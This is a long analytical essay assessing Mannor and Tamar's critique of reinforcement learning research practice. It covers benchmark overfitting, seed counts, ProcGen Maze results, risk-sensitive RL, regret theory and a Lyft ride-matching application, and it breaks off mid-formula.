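# Mannor and Tamar's "Towards Deployable RL": a critique of reinforcement learning research

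## The essay, its authors and the terms it uses

*Towards Deployable RL*, by Shie Mannor and Aviv Tamar, is an opinion essay of a few pages about research practice in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that collect as much reward as possible. Both authors work at the Technion, an Israeli institute of technology. The essay is dated 1 January 2023 and appeared on the preprint server arXiv and on Tamar's Substack, where the authors opened a comment section and invited other researchers to propose problems for the field to work on.

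In 2015 the company DeepMind published a program that learned to play Atari video games, and expectations for RL rose steeply. Mannor and Tamar recall promises that RL would be anything from "a path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) to the key to self-driving cars. Eight years later, they write, the general feeling is that RL has not lived up to expectations outside games. They blame "five popular research practices, which were relevant for 2015" but which they think now hold the field back. They object to researchers continuing these practices, not to their use in 2015.

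Mannor and Tamar want "deployable RL", meaning RL that works at scale, makes economic sense and can eventually be used in the field. They contrast it with the generalist agent view, the hope that training agents at large scale on many diverse tasks will yield a component useful for real problems. They consider that approach early-stage but don't dismiss it. They think the five problems affect both approaches, but direct their advice at deployable RL.

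### Reinforcement learning in one maze

Mannor and Tamar name very few test problems, but one of them, Maze, is small enough to show how RL works. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes a mouse that has to find the only piece of cheese in a maze and can move up, down, left or right.

The program that controls the mouse is the agent, and the maze is its environment. The state is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the walls, the mouse and the cheese are. Each move is an action. The agent gets a reward of 10 points for finding the cheese and no reward for anything else. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule. An episode is one attempt at the game from start to finish.

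The standard mathematical model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process. Tamar, Mannor and Shimkin's notes for a Technion course, *Learning and Planning in Dynamical Systems* (2019), define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Maze satisfies this assumption because the mouse's next square depends on its current square and its move, whatever route it took to get there. The probabilities in Maze are all 0 or 1, because a given move from a given square always has the same effect. In stock control, another example from the notes, the outcome is uncertain because tomorrow's inventory depends on how many customers turn up.

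The usual goal is the policy with the highest expected discounted return. If r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second and so on, the expected discounted return is

E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ]

where E is the average over everything that is left to chance, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Take γ = 0.9. A mouse that reaches the cheese on its fifth move scores 0.9⁴ × 10, about 6.6, and one that takes ten moves scores 0.9⁹ × 10, about 3.9, so the agent has a reason to prefer the short route. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end. The choice of γ matters a good deal: Cobbe and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.999, at which the same two mice score 9.96 and 9.91 and dawdling costs next to nothing.

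Tamar and colleagues separate planning, where the designer knows the probabilities and rewards in advance, from learning, where the agent has to discover them by trial and error. Maze is a standard shortest-path problem for someone who knows the rules, but an RL agent starts without them. It receives a 64×64-pixel image with no indication of which patch is wall and which is cheese, and it gets its first reward when it happens to reach the right square. It also can't memorise the best move for every state, because the mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 and every new layout adds new states. Deep RL therefore uses a neural network either to represent the policy directly or to estimate how good each action is, in the hope that what the network learns in some mazes carries over to others.

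### Benchmarks, Gym and sample complexity

A benchmark is a fixed test environment, or a collection of them, on which researchers compare algorithms by score. Atari is the best known. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned the games of the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, into RL problems. The agent observes one screen of 160 by 210 pixels, chooses among the 18 inputs that a one-button joystick allows, and typically receives as reward the change in the game's score since the last frame. Much of the appeal is that game designers had defined success decades earlier through the score, so researchers don't have to define it themselves. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) became famous for playing these games. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), it was the first algorithm to reach human-level control in a large fraction of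 them.

MuJoCo is a physics engine, software that computes how jointed bodies move and collide, but in RL papers the name usually refers to a set of simulated robots that run on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) describes one of them, HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that can run only forwards or backwards and whose reward is its velocity. The agent typically receives the position and speed of each joint rather than an image.

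ProcGen, the third suite in the essay, consists of 16 games, including Maze, for which an algorithm generates the levels. Because it can generate a practically endless number of them, researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on levels it has never seen, which they can't do within a single Atari game.

All three would be tedious to work with if each needed its own code, so Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, gave RL environments a common interface. It consists almost entirely of two commands. "Reset" starts an episode and returns the first observation. "Step" takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a flag that marks whether the episode is over. The agent's code calls "step" repeatedly until the episode ends. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, call Gym the de facto standard of the past decade. Their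 library is its maintained successor and includes eleven MuJoCo tasks.

Whoever writes a Gym environment decides what the agent observes, what it can do and what earns reward. Downloading the environment is convenient, but people who do so never have to face those choices.

Sample complexity measures how much interaction with an environment an algorithm needs to reach a given performance. Brockman and colleagues suggest one simple way to measure it, which is to count episodes until the average reward passes a threshold, such as 90 per cent of what a very heavily trained agent achieves. They wanted users to consider sample complexity as well as final performance, because anyone with enough computing power can raise final performance, and comparing results then measures differences in computing power instead of algorithms.

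Irpan gives the example of Rainbow, a 2017 refinement of DQN, which needed about 18 million frames per game before its median score across 57 Atari games matched human performance. That is about 83 hours of play for games that most people pick up in minutes. It was still a big improvement on the 2015 version of DQN, which had not matched human performance after 200 million frames. MuJoCo tasks, which involve no vision problem, still took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn.

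### Two insiders

Mannor received his doctorate from the Technion in 2002 under Nahum Shimkin, the third author of the course notes, then worked at MIT and McGill and has been at the Technion since 2008. His group has spent years on robustness, which he defines in *Robustness and uncertainty in dynamic decision problems* as making policies immune to changes in the environment. The essay also lists him as a member of Nvidia Research. Nvidia's list of his papers there includes one from 2023 on building RL-based congestion control for data centres into the company's network cards.

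Tamar was Mannor's doctoral student, then a postdoctoral researcher with Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley, and now works mainly on robotics, with the long-term aim of bringing robots into homes and hospitals. Mannor, Tamar and Yishay Mansour also wrote a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which they were still updating in November 2024.

Mannor and Tamar belong to the community they criticise, and they admit in the essay to having made their "fair share of mistakes". Each adds a footnote saying that the essay gives personal opinions, which neither the Technion nor Nvidia endorses.

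### Earlier versions of the argument

Little of the discontent was new in 2023. Irpan, who had worked on RL at Google, published his post in February 2018. He opened it by admitting that whenever people asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70 per cent of the time. Besides the amount of data RL needs, he complained that reward functions are hard to design and that results are unstable. On Pendulum, about the simplest control task in Gym, he ran the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run), and three of the runs failed. The best examples he could find of deep RL in production use were two projects at Google, one of which reduced the power consumption of data centres. He also pointed out that RL had no equivalent of the networks pretrained on ImageNet,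 a large collection of labelled pictures. People reuse those networks for many kinds of image problems. Mannor and Tamar draw the same comparison five years later.

Irpan's complaint, though, was with the technology. He thought it could improve, and invited people to ask him again in a few years.

Mannor gives a different explanation in *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, an undated post on his laboratory's blog with references up to October 2019. He asks why RL has no counterpart to ResNet, an image-recognition network design that gives an engineer most of a solution with little effort, and answers that researchers ask the wrong questions. He argues that most of the ingenuity in a real problem goes into defining it, and that the choice of algorithm matters less. He then derives five design principles from what an engineer would need from an RL system, and illustrates them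 mostly with cars.

The first is accountability, which means that the system can explain why it acted as it did, for example why a self-driving car crossed a lane or braked. Adaptivity means that it works under many conditions, including unforeseen ones, and copes when other drivers react to its behaviour. A system with awareness monitors its own performance, so that a car hands control back to the human when it is no longer driving well enough. What Mannor calls life-cycle consciousness covers building, testing, debugging and eventual replacement. For example, an anti-lock braking system works alongside tens of other systems in the same vehicle, and engineers must be able to check that it will still work when one of the others is updated. The last is scalability with resources, which means that more data and computing power should produce a better policy.

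Mannor writes that DQN-type algorithms satisfy only the last principle. Playing Go or the video game Dota 2 at the highest level is "a great exercise in scaleability" but, in his view, does not bring real-world systems much closer. He describes pessimists who hold that RL works only with huge amounts of data and on problems where one can overfit the test set, and he concludes that "so far, we have no indication that the pessimists are wrong."

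This is a designer's checklist, and Mannor offers no experiment to support it. His case against DQN is that it is hard to debug and that he finds it hard to imagine a real-world system that runs on it. By contrast, Tessler, a colleague writing on the same blog two years after Irpan's post, argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that better algorithms and massive parallel training had overcome the worst instability. But Tessler also complained that theorists and practitioners had drifted apart, that tuning obscured which methods were better, and that reviewers admired record scores and complicated algorithms too much. The 2023 essay repeats all three complaints in some form, so its diagnosis does not depend on believing that deep RL fails.

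Tamar had also addressed the theme in a 2020 keynote, *Real World RL Challenges*, at a workshop on that subject at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### The five charges

Much of Mannor's checklist survives in the essay, above all the life cycle and the point about defining the problem. Scale has become a more awkward subject. Deployable RL must still work at scale, but unequal access to computing power now figures among the grievances. The larger change is in the target. In the blog post Mannor described what a good system would look like, whereas the essay is about how researchers choose, run and publish their work. Its charges are these:

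1. Researchers overfit to particular benchmarks, and it is unclear what progress on those benchmarks has to do with value in the real world.
2. Most of them concentrate on sample complexity and ignore the engineering that a working system requires.
3. Theorists seldom produce results that explain what practitioners observe or suggest algorithms worth trying.
4. Benchmark comparisons mix up the merit of an algorithm with the computing power, tuning skill and prior knowledge of the people who ran it.
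5. Authors publish impressive one-off results, almost never report failures and leave readers unable to judge how stable a method is.

Mannor and Tamar don't name the researchers or papers they criticise. They say that their mission is not to blame anyone, and that they "will keep examples and references to ourselves". The reference list has only two entries, a 1952 book by the psychologist Kurt Lewin, cited for his remark that nothing is more practical than a good theory, and the 2015 DQN paper. About the closest they come to a checkable example is their statement that Maze, the game with the mouse and the cheese, remains unsolved. Their tact is admirable, but it weakens their argument. A sceptical reader has almost nothing to look up, and a researcher who recognises the bad habits can assume that Mannor and Tamar had someone else in mind.

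## The case against benchmark scores as evidence of progress

Three of the five criticisms, on overfitting, unequal resources and weak rigour, concern how well benchmark scores measure progress. Mannor and Tamar cite no studies to support these criticisms, so readers have to check each premise against other people's work.

Mannor and Tamar's premise that nearly every paper has to do well on a popular benchmark is the easiest to check. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) found 188 RL papers in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2022 and set aside those whose main contribution was theory. Of the remaining 144, 131 (91 per cent) compared the performance of two or more methods on test environments. Only 51 contained an experiment designed to find out how an algorithm works. The survey covers published papers, so it can't show what reviewers insisted on, but comparing methods this way is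 about as common as Mannor and Tamar say.

### Rankings that don't carry over

Mannor and Tamar's evidence for overfitting is that the best methods for Atari now look very different from the best methods for MuJoCo. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the two suites differ so much in what the agent observes and does that there is no reason to expect one method to be best at both. A fairer test would keep the task the same and change only the benchmark.

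In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) ran such a test. They trained three algorithms on each of two versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards without falling over, with 30 seeds. One version comes from Gym and the other from a rival DeepMind suite, and both run on MuJoCo. DeepMind's version has an extra joint, keeps the reward between 0 and 1, and lets the episode continue after a fall. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model that predicts what the environment will do. On Gym's Hopper, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On DeepMind's, they earned no reward, while SAC struggled but earned some. To check whether Gym's rule that a fall ends the episode explained the difference, Voelcker and colleagues also ran Gym's version without it. MBPO did worse, but SAC and ALM scored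 about the same as before, so the rule can't be the main explanation.

One robot and three algorithms are a small sample, but Cobbe and colleagues found something similar when they tested Rainbow, a refinement of DQN that had done very well on Atari, on ProcGen. With its default settings, it learned almost nothing. They had to run it on eight parallel workers and average the results before it performed reasonably well, and even then it was much less consistent across the 16 games than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps. Together, these results give good support to the premise that success on one benchmark is weak evidence of success on the next.

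ImageNet does better on this count. Voelcker and colleagues point to earlier work in which image classifiers kept their ranking when the test set changed. Mannor and Tamar instead compare usefulness. Engineers can reuse the "features" of an ImageNet network, which are the numbers it uses to describe a picture, and they can reuse the features that BERT, a language model from Google, produces for sentences. A network that has mastered Breakout gives them nothing comparable.

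Hung Yu Ling, who replied to the essay in the blog post *On RL Stagnation*, doesn't accept that overfitting is the main problem. Ling argues that small gains on a benchmark can matter, because cutting the word and character error rates of language models by a few decimal points has tangible value. This is true of error rates because people want fewer errors, but no one needs a HalfCheetah to run 2 per cent faster. The objection works only for benchmarks that measure something users care about, and Mannor and Tamar dispute that RL's benchmarks do.

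Ling makes a better point about the comparison itself, which is that computer vision and language processing are applications, while RL is a method. RL should therefore be compared with supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), which nobody calls stagnant even though most people still use the same few training procedures. Features learned from photographs are reusable because photographs have a lot in common, whereas RL problems such as solving a maze and controlling a warehouse robot have much less in common. Mannor and Tamar are right that RL benchmarks have produced nothing like ImageNet features, but the variety of RL problems may be as much the reason as researchers' habits.

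### What "tested on Atari" can mean

Even within one benchmark, a score depends on settings that readers seldom think about. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, trained DQN on Atari games while varying some of them:

- Frame skipping means that the emulator repeats the agent's chosen action for several frames before asking for another. The usual number is four, though early work on the benchmark used five.
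- The action set can contain all 18 joystick inputs or only those that do something distinct in the game at hand. In Phoenix, that leaves eight.
- In games with several lives, the software can end the episode when the agent loses one life, or only when the game is over.

All three had a large effect on scores. The rule about lives is the most awkward, because popular software libraries have different defaults for it. Gymnasium and Dopamine leave the option off, while CleanRL and StableBaselines3 turn it on, so two researchers who both use the defaults can publish scores for the same game under different rules.

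Scores also depend on the choice of games. Many researchers save computing time by using only some of the 60 or so Atari games, and they don't all choose the same ones. When Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets, their ranking changed. A researcher could benefit from this without cheating, just by picking a subset for innocent reasons and not trying any others.

Castro doesn't cite Mannor and Tamar, but he shares much of their diagnosis, including the risk of overfitting to academic benchmarks. Mannor and Tamar object that the benchmarks are artificial. Castro replies, in effect, that Atari is artificial in a useful way, because professional designers made the games for people to enjoy and RL researchers couldn't build in their own preferences. Reviewers also know the games well, and researchers have extended them with random disturbances, continuous controls and hidden information.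 He would keep Atari as a scientific instrument, analyse results game by game, and stop treating the total score as the goal.

I think this is a good answer to the complaint that benchmarks are artificial, since biologists learn a great deal from fruit flies without trying to improve the flies. It doesn't settle whether insights from Atari transfer to practical problems. Castro argues that they should, but his experiments only show how fragile the scores are.

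### How many runs a ranking needs

Irpan's ten runs on Pendulum, three of which failed, showed that luck plays a large part in RL results. Jordan and colleagues measured how many runs it takes to separate an algorithm's performance from luck. They ran eight standard algorithms on fourteen small classic environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart or crossing a grid. Each of the 112 pairs was run about 334,000 times, for a total of more than 37 million runs. With so many runs, they could treat the average results as the algorithms' true performance.

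They then imitated ordinary researchers by drawing a small sample of runs for each pair, say 10 or 50, and computing each algorithm's overall score. Around each score they put a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that should contain the true score at least 95 times out of 100. They calculated the interval with the bootstrap, a common technique that estimates uncertainty by resampling the same data many times. They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times for each sample size and counted how often the interval missed the true score.

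With few seeds, the confidence intervals missed the true value too often. Reliable intervals took 10, 50 or 100 seeds, depending on how Jordan and colleagues weighted the environments in the overall score. The weighting that needed only 10 produced intervals so wide that they seldom separated one algorithm from another. Jordan and colleagues therefore advise against trusting these intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per pair of algorithm and environment. Even at 100, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, and picking out the best of several similar algorithms could take 1,000 seeds or more. Well-known papers, including those that introduced PPO, Rainbow and SAC, used one to five seeds, and Castro's curves also average five.

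The figure of 100 comes from small problems, not from Atari or MuJoCo, and applies to overall rankings across many environments, so it isn't a universal minimum. If one algorithm is far better than another on a single task, a handful of runs will show it. But many papers claim modest improvements averaged over a whole suite, and the charge of weak rigour against them is well founded.

Mannor and Tamar also write that authors almost never report failures. They give no count, and Jordan and colleagues didn't collect one, so this remains an impression, though many readers of these papers probably share it.

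### Who can afford a good score

Requiring 100 seeds in every evaluation would take a lot of computation. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that training PPO on one ProcGen game at full difficulty takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor. A hundred seeds on all 16 games would take 38,400 hours, or more than four years on a single processor, for one algorithm. Mannor and Tamar's call for more rigorous evaluation therefore conflicts with their objection to conferences that prefer massive experiments to new ideas, because rigorous evaluation on a benchmark requires massive experiments. One way out is Jordan and colleagues' suggestion to rely less on rankings and more on small, controlled experiments that test why an algorithm works.

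There is good evidence that benchmark scores reflect resources and skill as well as an algorithm's merit. Castro recalls that the developers of SimPLe, an Atari method designed to learn from little data, reported that it beat Rainbow, but that other researchers then tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger than SimPLe. Network size also affects scores. When Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO with larger networks on ProcGen, it learned faster and did better on new levels, while a small network of the type used for DQN almost completely failed to learn.

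Resources don't fully determine scores, however. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave an algorithm called VSOP a short history of frames as input, a network suited to processing them, and then a larger version of that network. VSOP's average shortfall from a perfect normalised score fell from 0.58 to 0.36. PPO didn't benefit from the frames and the new type of network, and in some games it got worse. Jesson and Jiang also lacked the computing power to run several rival methods themselves and had to refer readers to the original papers, which illustrates the complaint about resources.

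Mannor and Tamar offer no such support for their further claim that unequal resources and a preference for huge experiments hold back long-term progress. They say only that these things "can inhibit" progress, which is hard to deny or test.

Ling accepts that unequal resources and weak rigour contribute to the problem but objects that they affect other fields just as much. If so, they can't explain why RL has lagged behind image recognition or language processing, which flourished despite the same troubles. That is a serious problem for the essay's account of stagnation, but it doesn't make benchmark scores better evidence of progress, since they mislead readers whether or not scores in other fields do too.

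### Maze in numbers

Mannor and Tamar's claim that Maze "remains unsolved" was correct when they made it. Some months later, Tamar and three colleagues published the best evidence for it, along with a large improvement, in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie et al., 2023). They trained agents on 200 mazes and tested them on new ones. The table gives average scores over eight seeds after 50 million training steps. LEEP was the best earlier method, and ExpGen is their own.

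| Method | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.45 | 5.78 |
| LEEP | 9.84 | 6.78 |
| ExpGen | 9.71 | 8.33 |

An agent scores 10 points for solving a maze and nothing otherwise, so PPO's average scores mean that it solved about 94 per cent of the mazes it had trained on and 58 per cent of the new ones. The standard scale for ProcGen scores sets zero at what an agent can achieve without seeing the screen, which for these mazes is 5 points, equivalent to solving half of them. PPO therefore did only slightly better on new mazes than an agent that couldn't see them.

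Few papers make this kind of comparison. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) scored random play on eight other ProcGen games. In Heist, a maze with locks and keys, PPO completed about 29 per cent of new levels and random play about 32 per cent, a difference well within chance. Keshari also found that the result can depend on how an agent chooses actions from its learned probabilities. In the game Miner, agents that chose actions at random in proportion to those probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels. The same agents scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Nine of twelve published ProcGen codebases used the first method without an explicit choice at the point of evaluation. Keshari's agents were weak because they were trained for only 8 million steps, but the results suggest that the complaint about rigour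 still applied in September 2026.

ExpGen starts from the observation that PPO memorises. Reward in a familiar maze teaches an agent one particular route, which is useless in the next maze. Exploring is harder to memorise, so Zisselman and colleagues trained a separate policy that ignores the cheese and tries to visit as much of the maze as possible. At each step it earns

r = log ‖s − s′‖

where s is a shrunken image of the current screen and s′ is the second most similar image from earlier in the same episode. The reward is high when the mouse is somewhere unlike the places it has been. This policy lost between 2 and 8 per cent of its score on new mazes, in two separate experiments, compared with almost 39 per cent for an agent trained to find the cheese.

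Exploring alone doesn't get the mouse to the cheese, so ExpGen also trains ten ordinary PPO networks. In a new maze, the ten networks vote on every move. If at least six agree, the mouse follows them. Otherwise, the exploring policy takes over for a short, random number of moves and brings the mouse to a different part of the maze, where the networks may agree again. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced the exploring policy with random moves, the score on new mazes dropped from 8.2 to 6.2, so the quality of the exploration matters. ExpGen needs eleven networks where PPO needs one, the sort of difference in resources that the essay warns about, although it still scored 8.0 with four voting networks instead of ten.

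ExpGen still failed to solve one in six new mazes, which gave it a score of 8.33 on ProcGen's Maze game. That is the best published score that I know of. Jesson and Jiang improved on earlier results across ProcGen as a whole, but they show their Maze results only as a curve, without a number to compare with 8.33.

"Unsolved" also needs a qualification. A mouse that knew the rules could solve the maze by following the right-hand wall, and Zisselman and colleagues used this strategy as the standard for judging their exploring policy. Maze is difficult because the agent has to learn from pixels and only 200 example levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that the performance gap between training and new levels closes if agents train on enough levels, in some games as many as 10,000, and generating more levels with ProcGen takes only computing time. The limit of 200 makes sense as a stand-in for real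 problems in which examples are scarce. If it is read that way, Maze is a fair example of a simple-looking problem that RL had not mastered.

Tamar's later work is also awkward for the claim that solving RL benchmarks yields no tangible value. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), which Tamar co-wrote, took ExpGen's idea of exploring when unsure, which came from Maze, and applied it to a real robot arm that learned to fit pegs into holes by imitating human demonstrations. The researchers hid the shape of the hole from the people giving the demonstrations, who then had to feel their way. After training on a square and a star, the robot inserted two new shapes, a plus and an ellipse, in 100 and 96 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 and 17 per cent after ordinary demonstrations. The network that processed the robot's camera images was pretrained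 on ImageNet, as Mannor and Tamar might have predicted.

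## What the essay says deployment requires

Mannor and Tamar charge RL research with "wrong focus", an objection they would make even if benchmarks ranked algorithms correctly. Most of the research behind those rankings is about sample complexity, but they think that people who want to use RL have other worries. Computing can be cheap compared with engineers' time, so an algorithm that halves the number of training steps may save very little. Labelled demonstrations, in which someone shows the agent what to do, can replace much of the trial and error. In many practical problems, a large part of the work is choosing useful states, actions and rewards.

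Gym supplies all three ready-made. Brockman and colleagues listed "Environments, not agents" among their design principles, meaning that they standardised the environment and left users free to write the agent as they liked. An engineer running a warehouse, by contrast, can download the agent but has to build the environment herself.

*Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024) tested how much these decisions matter by removing hand-made design choices from simulated robot tasks. On AllegroHand, a robot hand, replacing the engineered observations with raw ones cut the reward from 38,777 to 2,114. A good benchmark score therefore depends partly on the design choices of whoever built the benchmark.

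The code editor Cursor offers a small example of choosing a reward. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the company wanted it to stay silent when the programmer would probably reject the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), explain the idea with a threshold of 25 per cent. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

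0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25 per cent. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size, among other things. An algorithm with better sample complexity would have learned this behaviour sooner, but it couldn't have told Cursor which behaviour to reward.

Broader but less specific evidence also shows that deployment is hard. In *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues (2023) studied 357 questions about deployment on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The median wait for an accepted answer was 22.6 hours, against 8.8 hours for other questions about deep RL. They also surveyed 21 practitioners and researchers, and 81 per cent had had trouble with the RL environment. But much of that category is installing and configuring software, including Gym, so this result supports the complaint about engineering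 effort better than the claim about states, actions and rewards.

### When samples are expensive

Ling, in *On RL Stagnation*, agrees that researchers overemphasise sample complexity but would measure wall-clock training time instead. An algorithm that needs ten times as many steps but runs them a hundred times faster finishes in a tenth of the time, and researchers who get results sooner can try more ideas.

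Gathering large amounts of data by running faster than real time works in a simulator, but not with a patient or a factory. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, list learning from limited samples first among nine obstacles to practical use. They point out that real systems are often slow, fragile or expensive to run, and that feedback can take hours in industry and months in healthcare.

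Mannor co-organised a workshop on production-ready RL at the 2023 AAAI conference. In their summary for AIhub's *#AAAI2023 workshops round-up 3* (2023), the organisers criticised current algorithms for needing millions of data points and called for better sample efficiency. They also called for algorithms that need little computation, because a deployed system sometimes has less than half a second to decide.

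Mannor and Tamar disagree with Dulac-Arnold and colleagues less than it seems. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list expert demonstrations as one way to improve sample efficiency, so Mannor and Tamar's own suggestion is partly a remedy for data that is hard to collect. Their objection makes most sense against work that saves samples in a simulator, where samples are easy to generate.

### Stability, testing and two missing words

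Mannor and Tamar say a development process has to consider, among other things, stability, testability, ease of debugging, interpretability and integration with other software and agents. They don't define these, but most come from Mannor's earlier checklist. Stability is the easiest to measure. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measure it by counting the episodes that still fall short of the best known performance after training has settled.

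The essay never uses the words "safety" or "robustness", though some of its requirements overlap with them, since a system is easier to keep safe if people can test it and understand its decisions. Mannor and Tamar also want theorists to study "performance deterioration", which happens when a policy isn't robust to change. But a stable, well-tested program can still take risks that its owner would never accept.

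They can't have overlooked the subject, because they had worked on it together for years. Mannor (2019), in *Risk and Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty. Robust RL deals with an uncertain model. The engineer specifies a set of transition probabilities P that might be true, and the agent looks for the policy π that does best under the least favourable of them:

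max over π of min over P of E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Risk-sensitive RL deals with bad luck, which can occur even when the model is correct. Mannor compares a policy that wins or loses $1 on a fair coin toss with one that wins or loses $1,000. Both earn nothing on average, so they score the same under the usual objective. A risk-sensitive objective could subtract a penalty proportional to the variance, which is 1 for the first policy and 1,000,000 for the second.

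Another option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result in the worst few per cent of cases. When Mannor and his co-authors trained a Tetris player to maximise CVaR, its average score fell from 451 under ordinary training to 414, but its average in the worst games rose from 323 to 394. The slides also give a theorem, from a 2015 paper that Tamar co-wrote, which implies that protecting against bad luck also protects against a limited range of errors in the model. Maximising CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of cases is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who can distort the transition probabilities, provided that the distortions along any one path multiply to at most 20.

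Mannor recommends this kind of caution where failure has serious consequences, such as in finance, power grids, health and robotics. Deployable RL would need it there too, but the essay omits it, which is a real gap.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' nine challenges fill part of it:

| Challenge | Counterpart in the essay |
|---|---|
| Learning on live systems from limited samples | Mentioned as an overemphasised goal |
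| Delays in sensors, actions or rewards | None |
| Large state and action spaces | A complaint about theory that assumes small ones |
| Constraints that the system should never or rarely violate | None |
| Hidden information and changing conditions | Performance deterioration, in part |
| Several goals, or a poorly specified reward | The difficulty of choosing rewards |
| Fast decisions | None |
| Learning from fixed logs | Data acquisition and demonstrations, in part |
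| Policies that operators can understand | Interpretability |

The fourth row concerns safety. The standard approach is to maximise reward subject to limits on unwanted behaviour, such as how often a robot's joints exceed a certain speed. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that the limits also matter during training, because a learning agent explores, and that logs of past operation will rarely contain violations to learn from. An engineer can add a watchdog program that blocks dangerous actions, but an agent that isn't given the limits may come to rely on it.

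Their nine challenges leave out testing, debugging and integration. They turned all but the last into modified versions of simulated tasks such as balancing a pole and walking. These tasks are useful for studying delays or noise, but they don't involve the system design that Mannor and Tamar say is missing from Gym.

### Regret and the trouble with theory

The charge of "detached theory" begins with a flat statement that no real system has small finite sets of states and actions. Theorists have proved many results about such systems, often in terms of regret, which measures the reward an agent loses while it learns. If V* is the expected return of the best policy and Vₖ that of the policy the agent uses in episode k, the total regret after K episodes is

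Regret(K) = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K)

Suppose the best policy earns 10 points per episode. One agent earns nothing for 100 episodes and then plays perfectly. Another earns 9 points in every episode. After 1,000 episodes both have a total regret of 1,000 points, but most people would rather own the first agent.

Tessler argues that agents mostly train in confined settings, where early mistakes do no harm, so the relevant measure is usually simple regret, the shortfall of the final policy. In the example, simple regret is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Total regret is still the right measure when an agent learns on real customers, because every bad decision does some harm.

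Mannor and Tamar also call regret minimisation "overly pessimistic", but don't say why. This is probably because theorists often want guarantees that hold for every problem in a class, so the hardest problem determines the result. The blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* gives a good example, though it concerns sample complexity rather than regret. An agent chooses between two actions many times in a row, and only one sequence of choices leads to a reward. With 20 choices there are 1,048,576 sequences, and the agent has to try them blindly. Agents usually have more clues in real problems, and engineers bring prior knowledge that the theory leaves out.

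Some theorists are just as critical. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) concedes that many results depend on the number of states, which is effectively infinite in a complex environment. That supports the essay's criticism of theory, but the paper also treats inefficiency as an obstacle to real-world use, which contradicts the essay's claim that research has the wrong focus.

*An Incomplete Theory for RL* argues that the main problem is instead an assumption called Bellman completeness. Many algorithms learn a function that estimates how much reward will follow from each action, choosing it from a fixed set of candidates. The assumption is that using any candidate to calculate the estimates one step earlier gives a function that is also in the set. Adding a single function to the set can break this condition, but practitioners don't expect a slightly larger network to ruin their algorithm.

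Small finite models can still be useful. Mannor and Tamar accept work on them if it has a plausible path to real problems, and one line of such work leads to an application at the ride-hailing company Lyft.

### Lyft's drivers

To match drivers with passengers, Lyft's software collects the open requests and available drivers every few seconds, gives each possible pair a weight, and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total weight. Engineers had improved the system for years by choosing better weights. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how they used RL to learn the weights instead.

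They first had to decide what the agent was. A single agent controlling the whole city would have faced an unmanageable number of combinations, so they treated each driver as an agent. The state is the driver's location and the time, together with local supply and demand. The driver can serve a request for a reward equal to the fare, or stay idle for a reward of zero.

The system then estimates V(s), the amount that a driver in state s can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate for that state is $225. The weight of a trip is its advantage, the amount it adds to the driver's prospects:

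advantage = r + (1 − p)·(γᵈ·V(s′) − V(s))

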